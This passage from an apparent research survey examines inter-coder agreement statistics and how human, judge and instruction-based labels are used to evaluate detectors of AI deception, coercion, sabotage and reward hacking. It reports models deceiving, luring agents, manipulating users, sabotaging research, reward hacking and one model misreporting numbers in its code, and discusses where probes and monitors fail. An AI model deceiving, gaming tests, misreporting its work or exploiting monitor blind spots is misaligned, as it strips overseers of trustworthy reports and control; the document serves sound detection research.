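Gwet regards the low value as a defect and has a mathematical argument for this. Suppose each coder labels a transcript correctly with probability a, whether or not it contains coercion, and the coders' errors are independent. Raw agreement is then a² + (1 − a)², which doesn't depend on how common coercion is. Kappa does depend on it. With P for prevalence,

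κ = (2a − 1)²P(1 − P) / [(2a − 1)²P(1 − P) + (1 − p_a)/2]

If coders are right 99% of the time, kappa is 0.96 at a prevalence of 50% but 0.49 at a prevalence of 1%. These cases almost exactly match the two batches above. With ten coercive transcripts in 1,000, each coder finds practically all ten but also wrongly marks about ten of the other 990. Kappa falls by about half because the material is different, even though the coders and their skill are the same.

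Gwet also gives an extreme case in which two raters classify 125 people. Both choose the common category for 118 of them, and they disagree on the other seven. Raw agreement is 94.4%, Scott's pi is −0.03 and AC1 is 0.94. Gwet considers a negative score for such raters plainly wrong. But anyone who cares about the rare category has reason to worry about these raters, because each of the seven times one of them chose it, the other disagreed.

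Gwet's simulations are consistent with the algebra. With a prevalence of 95% and raters who guess 5% of the time, kappa was 32% to 39% below the "true" reliability, and AC1 was less than 1% below it. But Gwet simulated the raters using the model behind AC1, in which they flip a coin when unsure and are otherwise always right. Real coders who are unsure whether a remark is a threat probably don't flip a coin. In a batch where almost nothing is coercive, many will leave the remark unmarked.

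Krippendorff (2006) says explicitly in *Bootstrapping Distributions for Krippendorff's Alpha* that alpha describes data, not the people who produced them. On this view, the drop from 0.96 to 0.49 is correct. When half the transcripts are coercive, about 1% of a 99%-accurate coder's "coercive" labels are wrong, compared with about half when only 1% of the transcripts are coercive. The coders are just as accurate in the second batch, but their "coercive" labels can be trusted much less.

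Krippendorff's *Agreement and Information in the Reliability of Coding* (2011) adds that labels that hardly vary contain little information about reliability. It proposes reporting measures of that information alongside alpha, similar to the power of a statistical test. In the extreme case, neither coder marks anything in a batch. Raw agreement is then 100%, but this doesn't show whether the coders would recognise a threat. Alpha's formula gives 0/0 here, and Krippendorff sets the value to 0 by definition.

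*Do not force agreement* (2016) calls Krippendorff's separation of reliability from agreement an arbitrary redefinition, and points out that he once treated the two as synonyms. *Liberal-Conservative Hierarchies of Intercoder Reliability Estimators* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 experiment that compared seven measures with true reliability across 384 reconstructed coding sessions. Raw agreement accounted for 84% of the variation in true reliability, while kappa, alpha and Scott's pi each accounted for 31%. Those three were almost as closely related to how evenly the categories split as they were to true reliability. All six measures that correct for chance did worse than raw agreement. Some researchers now report raw agreement alone.

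The experiment is good evidence that kappa and alpha are poor guides to a coder's general accuracy, but much weaker evidence about rare categories. True reliability there correlated closely with the share of correct labels, and a coder who marks nothing in a batch where 1% of the items involve coercion still gets 99% of the labels correct.

Gwet's argument also depends on coders being equally accurate on coercive and innocent transcripts. Gwet acknowledges that without this assumption, even raw agreement changes with prevalence. Coders who violate it can produce the same table. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 transcripts are coercive, and each coder independently finds half of them and never marks an innocent one. Both coders find 10, each finds another 10 that the other misses, and both miss the last 10. The counts are again 10, 10, 10 and 970. AC1 is therefore 0.98, even though each coder misses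 half of the coercive transcripts.

The counts alone cannot show whether the coders mark too much or miss too much. Either way, when one coder applies the label "coercive", the other has only an even chance of doing the same, and a kappa of 0.49 is good reason to be cautious about using those labels to score a detector. It does not show that the codebook is bad, because excellent coders can get the same score. Kappa is also a poor way to rank concepts when one is common and another rare.

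Cicchetti and Feinstein's remedy was to report agreement separately for each answer. For "coercive", this is twice the number of joint "coercive" marks divided by the total number of "coercive" marks, which is 20/40, or 50%. For "not coercive", it is 1,940/1,960, or 99%. In the half-coercive batch, both figures are 98%. Publishing the four counts is even better, because readers can then calculate every measure in this section.

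### Where the cut-offs come from

The two best-known thresholds, 0.800 and 0.667, come from Krippendorff's textbook on content analysis. According to Zhao and colleagues, Krippendorff requires an alpha of at least 0.800 but would tentatively accept 0.667. *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a guide for users of the text-coding program ATLAS.ti, gives the advice in more detail, telling researchers to aim for 1.000, reject anything below 0.667, and in most cases treat 0.800 as reliable. The right cut-off depends on what the results are for, and should be stricter if they could put someone's life at risk.

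So the thresholds are conventions about acceptable risk. An alpha of 0.800 means that coders disagree a fifth as often as shuffled labels would, not that they agree on 80% of transcripts, as people often assume. In the half-coercive batch, shuffled labels would disagree on about 500 transcripts, so coders can disagree on 100 and still reach 0.800. In the batch with 2% marked, shuffled labels would disagree on about 39, so coders can disagree on only seven. Zhao and colleagues call this an evenness bias, because fixed cut-offs favour studies whose categories happen to split evenly.

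The other common standard is a set of verbal labels for kappa. *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) gives these labels alongside a general method for analysing agreement between observers.

| Kappa | Landis and Koch's description |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0.00–0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
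| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect |

According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that their bands for interpreting kappa were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guideline. They did not base the bands on evidence about how much disagreement is acceptable in a study. They classify a kappa of 0.70 as "substantial", but it is only tentatively acceptable by Krippendorff's standard.

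The bands were also meant for kappa, not for other measures of agreement. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, a study of clinicians diagnosing personality disorders, one pair of raters had a kappa of 0.565, or "moderate", and an AC1 of 0.757, or "substantial", on the same diagnoses. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* therefore advises against using the bands for AC1. In the coercion example, switching from kappa to AC1 would change the rating from "moderate" to "almost perfect" even though the labels stayed the same.

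### How certain is the number?

A kappa of 0.49 from 1,000 transcripts is an estimate, and another 1,000 from the same source would give a somewhat different value. A 95% confidence interval shows the size of this uncertainty. If researchers drew many batches and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the kappa they would get by coding every transcript in the source.

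Gwet's variance formula for kappa gives an interval of about 0.30 to 0.68 for the batch with 2% marked, which ranges from "fair" to "substantial". For the half-coercive batch, the interval is 0.94 to 0.98. Both batches have 1,000 transcripts, but nearly all the information about coercion in the 2% batch comes from the 30 transcripts that somebody marked.

The jackknife, a standard way to calculate such intervals, removes one transcript at a time, recalculates the coefficient, and measures how much the results vary. Removing one of the ten transcripts that both coders marked lowers kappa from 0.49 to 0.46, while removing one of the 970 that neither marked changes it by about 0.00001.

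Researchers usually estimate the uncertainty in alpha with the bootstrap, which builds many artificial data sets by drawing at random from the real one. In the newspaper study, Hayes and Krippendorff drew 239 pairs of ratings, the number in the original data, and repeated this 10,000 times. Their alpha of 0.76 had an interval of 0.71 to 0.81. They also estimated the chance that the true alpha was below a required minimum by counting how often the artificial values fell below it. The chance was about 1% for a minimum of 0.70 and about 95% for 0.80, so a researcher who needed 0.80 would have to revise the codebook.

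That is a more useful test than whether agreement is better than chance. The coercion coders pass the chance test comfortably, since their whole interval is above zero, but Hayes and Krippendorff consider that test irrelevant because it doesn't show whether the labels are close enough to perfect to rely on.

*Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient* (Hughes, 2022) found that a jackknife gives much better confidence intervals for alpha than the bootstrap. Krippendorff also notes that the bootstrap doesn't apply when agreement is perfect, when all the labels are the same, or when all but one are. This is a problem for rare concepts, because a small batch with few examples of coercion, for instance, can easily meet one of these conditions.

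### How many transcripts to double-code

When coders mark only a few transcripts, a single borderline one can decide whether the codebook passes. If each coder marks 2% of the 200 transcripts that the team in the earlier example kept back for its test, each marks four. Kappa is 1.00 if the two coders mark the same four, 0.74 if they have three in common, and 0.49 if they have two in common.

Krippendorff's textbook adapts a formula from Bloch and Kraemer for the number of units that two coders should both label:

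N = 2z² × [ (1 + α_min)(3 − α_min) / (4p(1 − p)(1 − α_min)) − α_min ]

Here α_min is the lowest acceptable alpha, p is the share of labels in the category, and z is 1.645 for a 5% risk of accepting unreliable data. With four equally common categories, p is 0.25 and the formula gives the two figures in ATLAS.ti's guide, 81 units for a minimum of 0.667 and 139 for 0.800. ATLAS.ti tells users to put in a smaller p when a category is rarer. The requirement then grows quickly:

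| Share of labels in the category | Units for a minimum of 0.667 | Units for a minimum of 0.800 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 103 |
| 25% | 81 | 139 |
| 10% | 172 | 294 |
| 2% | 802 | 1,363 |
| 1% | 1,591 | 2,702 |

When a category's share is below about 10%, halving it roughly doubles the number of units needed. With more than two coders, the 2 at the front of the formula becomes the number of coders, so three coders need 50% more units than two. ATLAS.ti also mentions a rule of thumb that requires far more units for rare categories, enough for chance to produce five agreements on each code. Two coders who each mark 2% of transcripts as "coercive" would agree on that code by chance in 0.04% of transcripts, so they would need 12,500 transcripts under that rule.

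Hayes and Krippendorff require the test units to be a random sample, or close to one, of the material whose reliability is in question. A team that lacks the resources for the larger sample can't meet this requirement by double-coding 103 transcripts, half of them coercive. The coders who are right 99% of the time would report a kappa of 0.96 from that batch, but their labels on ordinary transcripts would have a kappa of 0.49.

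## How well do people agree when they code AI transcripts?

In five studies from 2026, people labeled AI transcripts for deception, manipulation or coercion. Their agreement, measured by kappa or alpha, ranged from almost zero to above 0.9. Much of this variation comes from what the researchers asked people to judge and what material they gave them, so no single figure represents human agreement in general.

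### Five studies

Two of the studies used games, where the researchers know who has something to hide. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents choose among four rooms. Three rooms held food, the fourth was a "death room", and only one agent knew which was which. Three annotators sorted that agent's behaviour in 24 games into eight categories. The agent "disclosed" if it named the death room, "lured" if it proposed the room to another agent, and "withheld" if it kept quiet or went along with a plan that sent someone there. The annotators' agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.71.

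Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, built a Minecraft version of Among Us, a game in which imposters try to kill the other players without getting caught. Two authors labelled the imposters' moves and messages in 48 game logs, using 23 categories that range from pretending to do a task to inventing an alibi. They agreed with a kappa of 0.79.

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, recorded 1,035 people asking GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim, such as getting the user to spend money. Two trained annotators rated 17 of the conversations for manipulation on a scale from 1 to 5, and their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.61. They also rated how far the model pursued a hidden incentive and how much it personalised its advice. For 98 single turns, they named the tactic the model used, such as guilt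 or flattery.

The two annotators for *DECOR*, both experts in AI deception, coded the most material. They labelled 600 answers from DeepSeek-R1, and the "thought" the model wrote before each one, as deceptive or not. Cai and colleagues report a kappa of 0.836 for the answers and 0.870 for the thoughts.

Smith and colleagues recruited 247 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. These annotators read 300 conversations between AI agents and answered up to four yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether one agent had threatened the other. Only 53 conversations had two annotators, so agreement can be measured only on those.

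| Study | Coders | Sample | What they judged | Agreement between coders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Two experts | 600 answers | Deceptive or not | κ 0.836 (education 0.554, other four subjects 0.868–0.933) |
| Cai and colleagues | Same two | 600 thoughts | Deceptive or not | κ 0.870 (education 0.680, other four subjects 0.865–0.964) |
| Ahn and colleagues | Two authors who built the game | 48 game logs | 23 kinds of deception | κ 0.79 |
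| Casey and colleagues | Three annotators | 24 games | Eight categories | α 0.71 |
| Casey and colleagues | Same three | 24 games | Honest, mixed or deceptive | α 0.76 |
| Shen and colleagues | Two trained annotators | 17 conversations | Hidden incentive, 1 to 5 | α 0.80 |
| Shen and colleagues | Same two | 17 conversations | Manipulation, 1 to 5 | α 0.61 |
| Shen and colleagues | Same two | 98 turns | Which tactic | α 0.47 |
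| Smith and colleagues | Crowd workers, two per conversation | 53 conversations | Threat or not | κ 0.39 |
| Smith and colleagues | Same | 53 conversations | Persuasion or not | κ 0.17 |
| Smith and colleagues | Same | 53 conversations | All four questions | κ 0.27 |

### Agreement with a scorer and agreement between people

Smith and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.45 (95% interval 0.40 to 0.49) between the annotators and a language model that answered the same questions. The annotators agreed with the model on 75% of answers. Two annotators given the same conversation agreed with each other on only 68% of answers, for a kappa of 0.27.

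People agree with a machine more than with one another, as one would expect if each annotator makes a fair number of mistakes and the mistakes are scattered. Suppose every question has a right answer under the written rules, and each annotator finds it 80% of the time. Two annotators are both right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. A scorer that is right 92% of the time would agree with any one annotator on 75%.

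The 80% and 92% estimates come from the two agreement figures, so we would expect them to fit. They also imply that when two annotators agree, the scorer should agree with them 87% of the time. Smith and colleagues found 84%, a decent match for such a crude model. This doesn't prove that the scorer is 92% accurate, because the scorer and the annotators worked from the same instructions and may have misread them in the same way.

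Extra annotators would help a good deal if their errors were independent. A majority vote among three people who are each right 80% of the time is right about 90% of the time. But annotators clearly shared an error on the question of whether an agent had offered to change its proposal. They consistently ignored offers made after the reviewer had rejected the proposal, while the scorer counted offers made at any point. More annotators would probably have read the question the same way.

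The second half of the task produced the lowest figures. Annotators saw each passage the scorer had picked out, with its label, and said whether the label was correct. For false claims, the study's measure of deception, two annotators agreed on 77% of passages, but kappa was 0.01. Both accepted the scorer's label so often that they would agree on about 77% of passages by chance. When one annotator rejected a label, the other was hardly more likely than usual to reject it too. Showing people a label and asking whether it is correct may well encourage them to accept it.

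### Why the figures differ

Experts and game developers are near the top of the table, and crowd workers are at the bottom. Training probably explains some of this gap. The Prolific instructions for conversations about privacy law and software vulnerabilities told annotators that they did not need to be experts or follow the technical details. But no study gave the same transcripts to experts and crowd workers, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gap is due to training.

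Using expert coders can also make a codebook look more reliable than it is. Ahn and colleagues had the game's developers code the logs because outsiders would struggle to interpret them. Each developer first made a separate list of deceptive behaviours, one with 23 types and the other with 28. They then compared the lists, merged narrow types into broader ones, and dropped the one type that only one of them had. The kappa of 0.79 was measured on the same logs they used to create the categories, and they held back no unseen logs for a test. The paper is also unclear about how many logs the kappa covers, giving 48 in one place and a subset of ten in another.

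A PhD student who had not worked on the game then read five of the logs without seeing the list and came up with 16 categories. Eight of the original 23 categories had an exact counterpart among them, 11 had a broader or partial one, and four, all rare, had none. This is fairly encouraging evidence that the original categories don't just reflect how the developers see the game. It doesn't show whether a stranger given the finished codebook would assign the same labels.

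The same coders can agree less on a broad category than on a narrow one. Smith and colleagues' question about persuasion covered any urgency, framing or advocacy "beyond neutral factual presentation", which could describe most of what an agent writes when it requests approval. Their question about threats required a statement that rejection would have bad consequences for someone. Kappa was 0.17 for persuasion and 0.39 for threats. The annotators in Shen and colleagues' study gave the same rating for hidden incentives in 13 of 17 conversations, but for manipulation in only six. Coders can more easily judge whether an assistant keeps steering towards a particular goal than how manipulative it is.

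Ratings on the five-point scale matched exactly in six of 17 conversations for both manipulation and personalisation, yet alpha was 0.61 for manipulation and 0.46 for personalisation. Alpha penalises large disagreements more than small ones, so the disagreements over manipulation must have been smaller relative to the spread of the ratings.

When Casey and colleagues checked an automatic classifier, two rules caused most of the disagreement with it. The first separates "lured" from "withheld" by who first suggested sending another agent to the death room. The second codes an agent as "mixed" if it lured someone and later gave a warning. Merging the eight categories into three removes the first problem, since luring and withholding both count as deceptive, but leaves the second. The second problem may be why alpha rose only from 0.71 to 0.76.

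Agreement probably depends at least as much on the material as on the coders. The *DECOR* scenarios are close to direct requests for deception. In one, a celebrity's publicist wants a tweet inventing a health problem to excuse the celebrity's absences. The prompt includes the fact that the excuse is false, so annotators can compare the answer with the facts. People coding ordinary conversations don't have the facts laid out for them in this way.

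Deception was also common in the answers the experts coded, at 47%. The experts agreed on 91.8% of answers, as two coders would if each were right 95.7% of the time. For such coders, Gwet's formula for how kappa changes with prevalence gives 0.84, which matches the published figure. If only 1% of the answers had been deceptive, the same experts with the same accuracy would have had a kappa of about 0.17, the same as the crowd workers' score on persuasion.

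Prevalence can't explain the low score for education, because 43% of the answers in that subject were deceptive. Education made up a fifth of the material but accounted for 26 of the experts' 49 disagreements over answers. Cai and colleagues attribute these disagreements to the overlap between equivocation and a teacher's simplification. Carelessness and lack of training are unlikely causes, since both coders were specialists with a written protocol.

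None of the five studies used transcripts of deception that arose in ordinary use. The conversations in *The Hidden Puppet Master* come closest, because real people asked the kinds of questions they might normally ask, but the researchers had told the model whether to manipulate. The annotators' average rating for hidden incentives was at least 4 in every condition with a hidden aim and at most 1.5 in every condition without one. This wide gap helps to produce an alpha of 0.80, and subtler manipulation would probably lower it.

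Small samples make the rankings in the table less certain than they look. In Casey and colleagues' study, one annotator matched the automatic classifier on 18 of 24 games and another on 23, with kappas of 0.67 and 0.95. A rough calculation for the 53 conversations on Prolific gives a 95% interval of about 0.1 to 0.7 for threats and −0.1 to 0.4 for persuasion. These intervals overlap, so people may not agree more about threats than about persuasion. The result for education is firmer because, with 120 answers, its interval is about 0.40 to 0.71, well below the next-lowest subject at 0.868.

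### How often are people right?

To find out whether coders are right as well as consistent, researchers need material where somebody knows the truth.

Psychologists have a great deal of evidence on how well people detect lies, because they can ask volunteers to lie. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges. The judges had no training or special aids and decided in real time whether someone was lying. On average they were right 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths.

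Labels like these would make even a perfect detector look bad. Suppose a detector flags all 100 lies in a set of 200 statements and none of the 100 truths. Judges with this accuracy would call 47 of the lies and 39 of the truths deceptive. Scored against their labels, the detector would have a precision of 47% and a recall of 55%.

Experience does not seem to make people better at spotting lies. According to The Jury Expert's *looking for lying in all the wrong places* (2015), police interrogators, customs agents and lawyers are no better at it than anyone else. Poor eye contact and fidgeting, which many people treat as signs of lying, are about as common among people telling the truth.

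Judges can also make the same mistakes. Science News' *Lie defectives* describes a later analysis by Bond and DePaulo, who found that people believe liars who seem credible more often than honest people who don't seem credible. *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, a set of meta-analyses from 2011, found a correlation of 0.59 between how incompetent someone seems and how deceptive judges think they are. Two judges who share an impression like this will agree with each other, which would raise their measured reliability even when both are wrong.

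The 54% is a poor estimate of accuracy for coders of AI transcripts, because they can't see a face, have time to reread, and may have documents to check a claim against. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) is a closer comparison. In that study, a human researcher, standing in for a future misaligned AI, carried out AI safety experiments, some honestly and some with deliberate sabotage. Twenty-five auditors then completed 104 audits of the 22 resulting transcripts.

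The auditors had advantages that few coders have. They could spend 90 minutes on each transcript, use AI assistants and run experiments, and they knew that half of the transcripts were likely to be sabotaged. Their AUROC was 0.59 (interval 0.37 to 0.77), which is not significantly better than chance. The median auditor put the probability of sabotage at 54% for the sabotaged transcripts and 40% for the honest ones.

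With a threshold of 54%, the auditors caught 51% of the sabotaged transcripts and wrongly flagged 31% of the honest ones. If half the transcripts were sabotaged, 60% of their verdicts would be correct. With a threshold of 30%, they caught 82% but wrongly flagged 73% of the honest transcripts. More time may have helped a little, since AUROC was 0.51 after half an hour. Auditors fully identified the specific sabotage in only 17% of the cases where they could have, so some of their correct verdicts may have been right for the wrong reason. Two AI auditors, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.73 on the same transcripts. With so few transcripts, their lead over the humans could be luck.

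One expert who was trying hard not to get caught produced all of the sabotage, so this is a difficult test. People coding threats should do much better, because an explicit threat appears in the text. But concept detectors are often meant to find deception, and a skilled deceiver leaves as little as possible for a reader to notice. If a detector flags a transcript for deception and the coders see nothing wrong, their verdict is only weak evidence that the detector made a mistake.

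### When both readers have a point

In *Whose truth is it anyway?*, van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025) argue that disagreement often doesn't mean somebody has made a mistake, although the discussion so far has treated it that way. They say traditional text analysis assumes that a text has one correct reading, that disagreement means the labels are unreliable, and that consensus makes them valid. They draw on perspectivism, a movement in language research that treats differences between annotators as information about how different people understand a text.

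In an experiment run in the Netherlands and repeated in the United States, people judged whether political statements took a stance on an issue. People who knew more about politics were more likely to find a stance in statements that only hinted at one. These answers were wrong under a strict linguistic rule, because the words did not contain a stance. But these people may have understood what the party meant, and similar readers will take the same meaning from a newspaper.

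AI transcripts contain many sentences that coders can interpret differently. Suppose an agent tells a reviewer, "Of course, the team will remember how you handled this." A coder who has worked under a vindictive manager may hear a threat, while another hears an ordinary remark about reputation. Reading more carefully won't resolve the disagreement, because it comes from differences in what they know about offices.

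The argument also gives reason to doubt high agreement. Van der Velden and colleagues warn that annotators with similar backgrounds can agree on a reading that other people would reject. Two deception researchers labelled the *DECOR* answers, and two developers of the same game labelled the Among Us logs. Both pairs' kappas are among the highest in the table, but a kappa doesn't separate agreement that comes from the rules from agreement that comes from what the pair already had in common.

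Content analysts can reasonably reply that much apparent disagreement about meaning comes from an unclear codebook. Smith and colleagues tested a similar idea by rereading 48 cases where annotators had rejected the scorer's answer. In 12 of them, the scorer had broken its own rules. The researchers attributed almost all of the other 36 to ambiguous instructions. For example, when coding changed proposals, annotators excluded offers made after a rejection, although the guidance excluded such offers only once the agent had accepted the rejection. An example of a later offer that still counts might have resolved the disagreement. Examples could also clarify the two rules that divided people in *Four Bridges*, and none of these cases requires a theory of perspectives to explain it.

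The reply works less well for hints, because a rule can produce agreement by excluding them. If a codebook said that a message is a threat only if it names a harm, coders would agree that the remark about the team's memory is not a threat, but the reviewer might still give in to it. The strict definition is fine for deciding whether an agent broke a rule against explicit threats. A researcher studying whether agents intimidate people, however, also wants to measure how different readers react.

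In that second case, a majority vote discards information. If three of ten readers see a threat in one message and none sees a threat in another, the majority label for both is "not coercive". A detector that scores the first message higher would get no credit for it. Keeping the individual labels avoids this, and so does recording who the annotators are, as van der Velden and colleagues recommend.

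None of the five studies can show how much of its disagreement is of this kind, because no transcript had more than three human readers. A better test would give the same ambiguous messages to a larger and more varied group, clarify the rule, and repeat the test with new messages. If most of the disagreement disappeared, the codebook was the problem. If it persisted, and people with similar experience kept giving similar answers, the perspectivists would be right about that concept.

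## What have detectors been tested against so far?

Researchers have seldom scored concept detectors directly against human coders. Reference labels come from the instructions given to a model, outcomes that researchers can check, model judges, or human coders. Labels from each source contain different kinds of errors, so a detector's published score depends partly on which source its developers chose.

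### Labels from instructions

The easiest way to label a reply is by its prompt. If the researcher told the model to deceive, the reply counts as deceptive, and nobody has to read it. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) established this approach early in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They trained linear probes on two datasets, one of contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive and one of responses to simple role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes in more realistic settings, where the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations.

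The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still considered this too weak for a robust defence against deception. The ordinary chat was unrelated to deception, so the 1% rate is a poor guide to how often the probe would flag a lesson on fraud or a novel's dialogue in which a villain lies.

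Labels based on a model's instructions are wrong when the model doesn't follow them. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) gave several models different instructions and had a model judge look for deception in the replies. One prompt asked for the answer the model believed to be correct, delivered persuasively, and another asked for an incorrect answer made to look honest. On MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to say false things, the judge found deception in 19% of GLM-4.7-Flash's replies when the prompt asked for the truth and 81% when it asked for a falsehood. Some models refuse to lie or label their answer as incorrect, which deceives nobody, while others mislead without being asked.

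If a detector matched that judge on every reply, it would flag 81% of the replies labelled "deceptive" and 19% of those labelled "honest". Scored against the instructions, those figures would be its recall and its false-positive rate. A detector that only recognised the instruction would get a perfect score.

Instructed deception may also be unusually easy to catch. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Stickland (2026) tested this on a judge that reads a model's written reasoning, rather than on a probe. They added an irrelevant detail to a request, such as a remark about an airline's labour practices, and collected the cases where it changed the model's choice. The judge noticed the influence in 62% of cases when the prompt told the model to act on the detail and hide this, compared with 16% when the same detail was only a passing remark.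 In the instructed cases, the instruction tended to show up in the model's reasoning.

Probes may have a similar weakness. Asad and colleagues cite work showing that activation-based detectors perform substantially worse on models trained to lie than on models prompted to lie.

### Labels from known outcomes

Researchers can also set up tests where they know the right answer, for example by building a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known trait. In an early example, Anthropic used models trained to behave normally until a hidden trigger appeared. It trained its "defection probes" on pairs as simple as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered yes and no. The probes predicted when the models would misbehave with an AUROC above 99%. These labels are about as certain as labels can be, but a trait that arises by itself may look different inside the model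 from one that researchers trained into it.

Another way is to put the facts in the prompt. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, trained a probe on DolusChat, a dataset of 65,000 examples. Each contains some background facts, a user's question, and two answers, one truthful and one deceptive. Anyone can check the answers against the facts. But people or other models wrote the answers in advance, so the model being probed reads a lie rather than producing one. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore also had the model produce its own pairs of answers, but they again relied on a model judge to verify them.

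Their probe's false positives could also rise to impractical levels when it was trained on one dataset and used to check responses from another. A test on held-out examples from the training dataset would not have revealed this.

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026) applies probes to reward hacking, in which a model earns credit for a task without doing what its developers wanted. Goodfire, an interpretability company, started with simple synthetic code examples and subtracted the average activations of one group from those of another to get a direction. To interpret the direction, Goodfire looked at the internet texts that activated it most. One was about computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests, and another was about an AI system that cheated by hiding information it would need later.

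That is decent evidence for the probe's name, but it doesn't show how often the probe is right. Goodfire also reports that its probes catch hacks that model judges miss when reading a model's reasoning. This result is useful if true, but checking it requires labels from a source other than those judges, since they supposedly missed the hacks.

Goodfire also reported very high rates of hacking, from 50% to 96% of attempts across three open models and three benchmarks. Where the rate is 96%, a detector that flags every attempt has a precision of 96%. Goodfire's description of hacking includes reasoning about hidden tests, so the rates would be lower under a codebook that counted only attempts to exploit the tests.

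Checkable outcomes show what happened but not why. A program that fails a hidden test may contain a cheat or an ordinary bug, and an answer that contradicts the prompt may be a lie or a misreading.

### Labels from model judges

A model judge can apply a written rule to every transcript, so it is the obvious choice when a probe needs a million labels. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) used one to train a probe on Beam, a large model built by their company, Reflection AI. The probe is meant to detect harmful requests from users and harmful help from the model.

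A language model divides each conversation into passages, each covering a single request, action or explanation. For each passage, the judge answers a fixed set of questions about the company's cyber policy, using only the conversation up to that point. When an answer is unclear, it moves to a more specific question or follows both possible answers. The passage gets a label only if every path leads to the same verdict. Because each passage is labelled separately, a refusal counts as harmless even if the request was harmful. Labelling by instruction would miss this distinction.

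The test set had about 117,000 labelled passages from 6,282 conversations. The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages and flagged 5.44% of the benign conversations, or about 188 of 3,454. These two rates can't be combined to get a precision because the first is per passage and the second is per conversation.

Passages stayed unlabelled if the judge's paths disagreed on them. The probe could use these passages as context, but they were excluded from training and scoring. Excluding them from training is sensible, since a doubtful label can teach the probe something false. Excluding them from scoring, however, removes the cases that a detector is most likely to get wrong. Suppose the judge labels 1,000 passages harmful and the probe catches 931 of them, a recall of 93.1%. If another 200 harmful passages were left unlabelled and the probe catches half of those, its recall over all 1,200 is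 86%.

The judge's labels may also favor the probe in comparisons. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model prompted to apply the same policy in a single step, caught only 72.7% of the harmful passages, 20 points fewer than the probe. But the probe was trained on more than a million of the judge's labels and could have learned to reproduce its labeling patterns, including its mistakes. Alfano and colleagues also ran both on CyberSecEval, a separate benchmark whose labels come from how its requests were written. There the probe caught 78.7% of harmful requests, only three points more than Kimi K3's 75.5%, and Kimi K3 flagged about half as many benign ones. The lead probably shrank partly because CyberSecEval consists of isolated requests, while the probe was trained on long conversations. It is hard to separate this effect from the effect of training on the judge's labels without third-party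 labels for the long conversations.

Judges can also disagree when applying the same rule. Asad and colleagues had four models judge the same 600 responses for deception using an identical rubric. Agreement between pairs of models ranged from a kappa of 0.39 to 0.80. GPT-5-Nano, the judge they used for their main results, was in the pair that agreed least and tended to find more deception than the stricter judges. A detector's measured false-positive rate could therefore change a good deal if its developers switched judges.

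Using several judges helps only to a limited extent. Duzan and Stickland rescored their cases with five combinations of judge and prompt. For passing remarks, their original judge had detected the influence in 16% of cases. Counting every case that any of the five combinations caught raised this only to 27%, because the judges mostly missed the same cases.

### Labels from human coders

Few published tests, if any, score a probe directly against independent coders. The closest material comes from METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR had begun using language models to monitor its tests for behaviour that could distort the results, but it had no trusted labels to check these monitors against. It therefore built MALT, a set of transcripts labelled for behaviours such as reward hacking and sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). MALT includes 103 unprompted examples of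 generalised reward hacking, as well as runs that METR confirmed to be benign.

METR found its natural examples through a mixture of human labelling, keyword searches and investigations of suspicious scores. Keyword searches find cases in which the model used the expected words, and suspicious scores reveal hacks that worked too well. All three methods could miss a hack that had an ordinary score and in which the model didn't use the expected words. A monitor may therefore have higher recall on MALT than it would on everything that METR's models did.

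A model's honest-sounding account of its work can also lead people to reject a correct label. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the LessWrong user peralice (2026), describes testing Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempt a model to cheat. An automated grader marked a few attempts as cheating. After skimming them, peralice assumed that the grader had bugs, because the model's account sounded so honest. peralice then looked more closely and found that the model had misreported numbers in its own code, which materially changed what the solution did. If the first reading had been used as the reference label, the grader's correct flags would have counted as false alarms.

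### Anthropic's monitoring of training transcripts

Developers also use detectors without any reference labels, to find transcripts worth reading. Anthropic describes such a system in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It works in six steps:

1. **Name the concepts.** Anthropic listed concepts in advance, including reward hacking, deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. An automated pipeline built contrasting pairs of texts and used them to find matching features. Anthropic added other features that had stood out in earlier investigations.
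2. **Score the transcripts.** It periodically sampled transcripts from training and recorded each feature's highest activation anywhere in the transcript.
3. **Flag the extremes.** It flagged a transcript if that value was in the 99th percentile of a calibration set, a collection of transcripts used for comparison.
4. **Group them.** A system based on Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters of similar cases.
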